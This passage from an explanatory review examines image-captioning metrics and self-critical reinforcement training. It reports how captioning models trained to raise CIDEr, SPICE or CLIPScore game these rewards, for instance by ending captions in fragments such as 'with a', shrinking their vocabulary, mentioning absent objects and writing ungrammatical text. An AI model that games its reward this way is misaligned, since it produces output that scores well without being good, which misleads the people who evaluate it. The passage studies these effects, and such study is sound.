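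Better matching helps with paraphrase. BERTScore, which compares words as vectors, reached 88.6% on FOIL with a single reference. That is more than the 84% available from exact matches and guessing, so it must also get useful information from related words. In the Reformulations test, MPNetScore chose the correction 18 percentage points more often than CIDEr, using the same references and no image. Kilickaya and colleagues found a smaller benefit from Word Mover's Distance, which measures how far one caption's word vectors are from another's. It was right on 83% of their pairs, compared with 81% for CIDEr.

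More sophisticated matching can introduce new errors. SPICE was right on only 65% of those pairs, and its score for the life-jacket caption fell from 0.40 to 0 when "guy" and "vest" replaced "man" and "jacket". Kilickaya and colleagues suspect that SPICE either analysed the sentence wrongly or failed to match the synonyms. Word vectors have a different weakness. Words that occur in similar sentences, such as "dog" and "cat", can have similar vectors even when only one is true of the picture.

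Averaging scores over many captions removes errors that are as likely to help one system as another. Berger, Abend and colleagues provide some evidence that this works. They trained a model to imitate the human corrections and used it to revise other models' captions. For four relatively weak captioning models, average BLEU-4 and CIDEr rose on all three test collections, and people preferred the revised caption overall in 76% of a sample. Average BLEU-4 can therefore reflect a large improvement in a system's captions, even though BLEU-4 doesn't reliably score a single corrected caption above the original. For the strongest model, BLIP, average BLEU-4 fell by between 3.5% and 6.5%, while METEOR rose slightly.

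But averaging doesn't remove a bias towards one system's style. *EditInspector* (2025) compared models that describe how an edit changed an image. GPT-4 had the best METEOR, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores but was the least accurate model and invented the most. It also listed the most changes on average, which gave it more chances to match something in the reference.

Rohrbach and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a model trained to make its captions hard to distinguish from human ones. It scored lower on CIDEr than the same kind of model with standard training (79.3 against 100.4), but it mentioned absent objects in fewer of its captions (8.2% against 10.7%). Human evaluators had earlier judged the two models about equally good.

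References remain useful even when a metric has access to the image. Sarto and colleagues found that two learned metrics, HICE and PAC-S, were much worse at detecting FOIL's wrong nouns when they had no references. Hessel and colleagues found that reference-based metrics agreed best with people on news captions, which often depend on information that isn't visible in the photograph.

None of these remedies allows a score computed only from text to check a detail that no reference mentions. The caption with the warning sign gets a BLEU-4 score of 0.43, and 0.91 under the 2005 METEOR formula, whether or not the sign is in the image. A formula can penalize unmatched words heavily, as BLEU does, or lightly, as METEOR does, but without the image it can't penalize only the false ones.

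## What happens when models are trained to raise the score

Comparing a metric with human judgement can't show how well it scores captions that no system has written yet. Training a model to raise the score makes anything that earns a higher score more common in its captions, whether or not people value it.

Suppose each possible caption's score is its quality plus an error, and the two are independent with equal variance. The score then correlates with quality at 0.71, which would be excellent for a captioning metric. But if training moves a model towards captions that score two points above average, only one of those points is quality on average, and the other is error.

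Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, argue that a captioning metric should give high scores to captions that people consider good, and only to those. SPICE agreed best with the human judgements in the 2015 COCO challenge, but it largely ignores how a sentence reads and can give high scores to bad captions. When Liu and colleagues trained a model on SPICE alone, it wrote long, repetitive sentences. For a photograph of a fire engine, it described a double-decker bus and wrote "with a bus on the street" twice. The paper shows examples of this repetition but does not measure how often it occurs.

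### Self-critical training, step by step

Captioning models usually start with *likelihood training*, which gives the model an image and the first few words of a reference caption, then raises the probability it assigns to the next word. But when the model writes its own captions, it has to continue from its own words, including any mistakes. Likelihood training also doesn't directly raise the scores that researchers report. Those scores jump when a single word changes, so gradient descent, the usual training method, can't be applied to them directly.

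Rennie and colleagues proposed a way around this in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (2016). Their method became the standard second stage of training, usually with CIDEr-D as the reward:

1. The model samples a caption for a training image, choosing each word at random according to its probabilities.
2. It also writes a *greedy* caption, always taking the most probable next word.
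3. A program computes the CIDEr-D of both captions against the references.
4. If the sampled caption scores higher than the greedy one, training makes its words more probable. If it scores lower, training makes them less probable.

In symbols, the parameters θ move in the direction

$$\left(r(w^s)-r(\hat{w})\right)\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w^s \mid I)$$

where r is the score, w^s the sampled caption, ŵ the greedy caption and I the image. Subtracting the greedy caption's score makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction.

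Suppose the greedy caption for the beach photograph is "a brown dog is running across the beach", which had a CIDEr-D of 3.1, and the sampled caption is "a brown dog runs across the street", which had 3.9. The difference is +0.8. Suppose also that after "runs across the", the model gave "beach" a probability of 50%, "sand" 30% and "street" 20%.

A model computes these probabilities from a number z for each word, with p proportional to e^z. If training could change these numbers directly, with a step size of 0.5, it would add 0.5 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.32 to the number for "street". It would subtract 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.20 from the number for "beach" and 0.12 from the number for "sand". The new probabilities would be 43% for "beach", 28% for "sand" and 29% for "street", although real training takes much smaller steps.

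The false word becomes more likely because every word in the sample gets the same credit, and the other six words match the references well. Later samples ending in "sand" would score higher and could reverse this. The puppy caption is less likely to recover, because it scored 0.2, so the difference is −2.9. If "puppy" had a probability of 10% and "dog" had 90%, the same step would cut "puppy" to less than 1%, and the model would rarely sample it again.

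Liu and colleagues assign credit more precisely. At each word, their method completes the caption several times and averages the scores to estimate how much that word choice contributes.

### How much the scores rise

Guo, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior*, trained a model on COCO with the self-critical method. With scores multiplied by 100, its CIDEr rose from 95.1 to 105.7 and its BLEU-4 from 29.2 to 32.3. ROUGE-L rose by only 1.0 and METEOR by 0.4.

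Liu and colleagues trained the same model on different targets and submitted its captions to the COCO server. One target was a weighted mix of BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE and CIDEr. Another was SPIDEr, an equal mix of SPICE and CIDEr:

| Training target | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 29.4 | 25.1 | 53.1 | 94.7 |
| BLEU-4 | 34.6 | 24.9 | 55.0 | 96.6 |
| CIDEr | 33.3 | 24.9 | 54.8 | 99.5 |
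| The mix of four metrics | 33.2 | 25.7 | 55.0 | 101.3 |
| SPIDEr | 32.2 | 25.1 | 54.4 | 100.0 |

Training on BLEU-4 gave the highest BLEU-4 score. Training on CIDEr also raised BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L, since all three reward shared phrases, but METEOR fell slightly. The model trained on the mix of metrics had a higher CIDEr-D score than the one trained on CIDEr alone, so training on one metric alone isn't always the best way to raise it.

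### Did people like the captions better?

Liu and colleagues then had people rate the captions that three of these models generated for 492 COCO images. Three raters judged each caption as bad, okay, good or excellent, and the majority decided its rating. A caption was bad if it missed the main content or described something obviously absent.

Raters judged 38% of the likelihood-trained model's captions to be better than bad. The model trained on the mix of four metrics did significantly better (p = 0.003). The SPIDEr-trained model beat the mix-trained model by 4 percentage points (p = 0.014), although it scored lower on every metric on the COCO server. Captions written by people, rated separately, reached 87%.

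Training on overlap metrics can therefore produce captions that people judge to be better. The study doesn't establish that training on CIDEr alone would do so, because the raters did not see captions from the model trained only on CIDEr. "Okay" was also a lenient rating, since its definition allowed captions that weren't specific to the image.

Sharif, White and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Composite Metrics for Improved Caption Evaluation*, point out that Liu and colleagues did not test how well SPIDEr correlates with human judgement. The ratings support SPIDEr as a training target but do not measure how well it ranks existing captions. *Context-Aware Visual Policy Network for Fine-Grained Image Captioning* (2019) reports that CIDEr and SPIDEr gave the best overall results as rewards, but that SPICE makes SPIDEr slow to compute. This may be one reason CIDEr-D remained the usual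 choice.

### Captions that stop in the middle

Guo and colleagues found that 46.4% of captions from one self-critical model and 43.7% from another ended in fragments such as "with a" or "on a". One of these captions, "a tall building with a clock tower with a", had a CIDEr of 160.1. Removing the fragments lowered the second model's average CIDEr from 105.7 to 100.8, erasing about half its gain from self-critical training.

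To prevent such endings, they allowed the model to choose a word only if it completed a sequence of three or four words that occurred at least five times in the training captions. This cut the choice from more than 9,000 words to 56 on average. With four-word sequences, the restricted model's CIDEr was 102.0, lower than the unrestricted model's 105.7. Yet when volunteers compared the two models' captions for 200 images, they preferred the restricted model's 400 times and the unrestricted model's 251 times, with 349 ties. A looser restriction, based on a neural language model, removed the fragments and kept CIDEr at 105.9.

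Hu, Cavicchioli and Capotondi (2023), in *A request for clarity over the End of Sequence token*, traced the fragments to training code that leaves out the end marker when it computes CIDEr-D. A captioning model ends each sentence with this invisible marker. If CIDEr-D counts it as a word, a caption that stops after "with a" contains an ending that no reference has, whereas without the marker the fragment is a common phrase that may match a reference.

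They trained the same model with and without the marker from four different starting points. Leaving out the marker raised the average CIDEr-D on the test images from 128.9 to 130.9, but 49.6% of the captions then ended in fragments. Once these fragments were removed, the average was 127.3, lower than with standard training. Only the treatment of the marker differed, so this is strong evidence that leaving it out caused the fragments. Guo and colleagues' model produced fragments about as often, so it probably lacked the marker too.

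CIDEr-D's length penalty does little to discourage the added fragment, because two extra words lower the score by at most about 5% when the caption already has the same length as the reference. They may not lower it at all on COCO, where model captions are often slightly shorter than the references. Clipping doesn't discourage the fragment either, unless it repeats words.

Hu and colleagues checked 25 captioning papers from 2018 to 2022. Eight left out the marker, 12 included it and five had no available code. Leaving it out raised the score of one 2019 model, AoANet, by 3.4 points on the test images. Hu and colleagues report a gap of only 1.8 points between the leading systems of 2019 and 2020, so this choice could easily change a ranking.

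### Fewer words and more generic captions

Honda, Watanabe and Matsumoto (2022), in *Switching to Discriminative Image Captioning by Relieving a Bottleneck of Reinforcement Learning*, compared three models with and without self-critical training. They counted how many different words each model used on the COCO test images. They also tested how often a search program could find the right image among all the test images from its caption alone, which is harder if the caption is generic:

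| Model and training | CIDEr | Different words | Right image ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Att2in, likelihood | 110.7 | 689 | 19.0% |
| Att2in, self-critical | 117.4 | 445 | 16.3% |
| UpDown, likelihood | 109.2 | 878 | 21.8% |
| UpDown, self-critical | 122.7 | 577 | 21.1% |
| Transformer, likelihood | 112.2 | 935 | 26.5% |
| Transformer, self-critical | 127.7 | 753 | 26.6% |

Self-critical training reduced the vocabulary of all three models by 19% to 35%. Its effect on how specific the captions are is less consistent, since only Att2in's captions became clearly harder to match with their images. Honda and colleagues also show four different photographs to which the Transformer gave exactly the same caption, though this example doesn't show how often that happens. *Describing like humans* (2019) also found that a CIDEr reward drastically reduces vocabulary, and that a reward based on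 finding the right image leaves a larger one.

Honda and colleagues explain the loss as a feedback loop. After likelihood training, a model already gives common words too much probability, so it samples them most often. Training to raise the score can reward only words that the model samples, so common words gain even more probability at the expense of rare ones.

They reversed the effect by retraining only the last layer of the Transformer on human captions for one pass through the data, with extra weight on words to which the model had given too low a probability. The model's vocabulary rose from 753 to 1,776 words, and the share of captions that led to the right image rose from 26.6% to 32.5%, but its CIDEr score fell from 127.7 to 103.1.

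In a human evaluation of 50 images with five raters each, the retrained model's captions scored higher than the original's for describing what was characteristic of the image (3.34 against 3.00). Correctness and fluency barely changed, rising from 4.42 to 4.45 and from 4.83 to 4.84 out of 5. CIDEr therefore fell by almost 25 points with no visible loss of quality. The original scores were also high, so self-critical training had not made the captions generally bad.

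### More objects that aren't there

Rohrbach and colleagues used their measure of absent objects to compare five models before and after self-critical training:

| Model | CIDEr, likelihood | CIDEr, self-critical | Captions with an absent object, likelihood | The same, self-critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 | 93.0 | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| FC | 95.8 | 103.9 | 15.4% | 14.4% |
| Att2In | 102.0 | 106.7 | 10.8% | 12.2% |
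| TopDown | 107.6 | 117.2 | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 | 120.6 | 8.3% | 10.4% |

CIDEr rose for every model, but three of them mentioned absent objects more often. These three use attention, which lets a model focus on different parts of the image as it writes. Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that CIDEr doesn't penalize mentions of absent objects enough. *Let there be a clock on the beach* (2021) also found that self-critical training raises both the scores and the number of these errors.

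Part of the increase may come from how the models choose their final caption. Rohrbach and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several partial captions and extends the most promising ones. When the search kept five partial captions, 12.2% of the self-critical Att2In model's captions mentioned an absent object. The figure was 10.8% when the search kept only one, no higher than for the likelihood-trained model.

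### What CIDEr-D prevents

CIDEr-D's defences against padding and repetition seem to work. In Honda and colleagues' comparison, self-critical training lengthened the captions of Att2in and UpDown by only 0.1 words on average. The share of repeated n-grams within a caption rose slightly, from 3.9% to 4.1% for Att2in and from 3.3% to 3.6% for the Transformer, compared with 2.4% in human captions. Training on SPICE alone, which has neither clipping nor a length penalty, produced much more repetition. A direct test of the defences would compare models trained on CIDEr with models trained on CIDEr-D.

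Self-critical training can even reduce repetition in models prone to it. *Semi-Autoregressive Transformer for Image Captioning* (2021) presents a model that writes several words at a time and tends to repeat words or leave content out. Its examples suggest that self-critical training makes both faults less common but doesn't eliminate them.

### Training on CLIPScore

A reward that uses the image can go wrong as well. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) trained one model on several targets, including CLIPScore:

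| Training target | BLEU-4 | METEOR | CIDEr | CLIPScore | Right image ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 32.5 | 27.2 | 110.3 | 0.758 | 21.8% |
| CIDEr | 38.2 | 28.7 | 124.9 | 0.759 | 20.9% |
| CLIPScore | 6.2 | 18.7 | 11.2 | 0.860 | 42.5% |
| CLIPScore and grammar | 16.9 | 24.9 | 71.0 | 0.793 | 35.8% |

Training on CIDEr raised CIDEr by 13% but left CLIPScore almost unchanged. Training on CLIPScore raised CLIPScore by 13%, but CLIP had learned little grammar in its own training, and the captions often had broken grammar and repeated words. One ended with "outside a terminal window motion position area motionn". When used as search queries, these captions found the right image more often than human captions did (42.5% against 29.5%), but the search also used CLIP, so it isn't an independent test.

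To repair the grammar, the researchers damaged human captions by repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words. They then trained a small addition to CLIP to tell the damaged captions from the originals. If g is the probability it gives that a caption is grammatical, the new reward is

$$R = 2\cdot\text{CLIPScore} + g$$

Ten people compared the resulting captions with those of the other models on 50 images. They preferred the resulting captions in 51.0% of comparisons with the CIDEr-trained model, and that model's captions in 30.8%. Against the likelihood-trained model, the figures were 49.0% and 41.8%. These results give no sign that people liked the CIDEr-trained captions better than the likelihood-trained ones, unlike the result for Liu and colleagues' mix. However, this comparison of the CIDEr-trained and likelihood-trained models is indirect, and the images came from the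 web instead of COCO.

### Rewards based on questions and judges

Some recent work rewards captions for being useful. In *CapRL* (2025), a vision-language model writes multiple-choice questions about an image. A language model that can't see the image then answers them from the caption. The reward is its accuracy over N sampled questions:

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{answer } i \text{ is correct}\right]$$

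A caption can earn this reward for a detail that no reference mentions, such as the warning sign on the beach, if one of the questions is about it. But longer captions contain answers to more questions, and *CapRL++* (2026) reports that captions kept getting longer during training when the reward had no term for length. The accuracy measures what a language model can extract from a caption, so a higher reward isn't evidence that people would prefer to read that caption.

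Other rewards try to separate the qualities that people judge. *CCCaption* (2026) separately rewards how many facts about the image a caption covers and how many of the caption's claims are true. In *VCap* (2026), a model that is given the image scores correctness, completeness and text quality from 0 to 10, using a reference only as extra information. But a captioning model can still learn to write captions that such a judge wrongly scores highly.

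Overlap metrics are still used in training. *Generalizable Geometric Image Caption Synthesis* (2025) rewards captions of geometric figures partly for helping a language model solve a problem, and partly for overlap with a reference, scored as 70% ROUGE and 30% BLEU-4. The overlap reward gives the model some guidance early in training, when useful captions are still rare.

Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva (2025), in *The Devil is in the EOS*, got longer captions by training models only to make the end marker less probable, without scoring the captions' content. On a collection of detailed captions, one model's average length rose from 10 to 21 words. Its score on CAPTURE, which compares objects, attributes and relations with those in the references, rose from 39.8 to 48.1, but GPT-4's rating of the captions' coherence fell from 3.59 to 3.25 out of 5. Across the models they tested, the extra detail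 came with more invented content.
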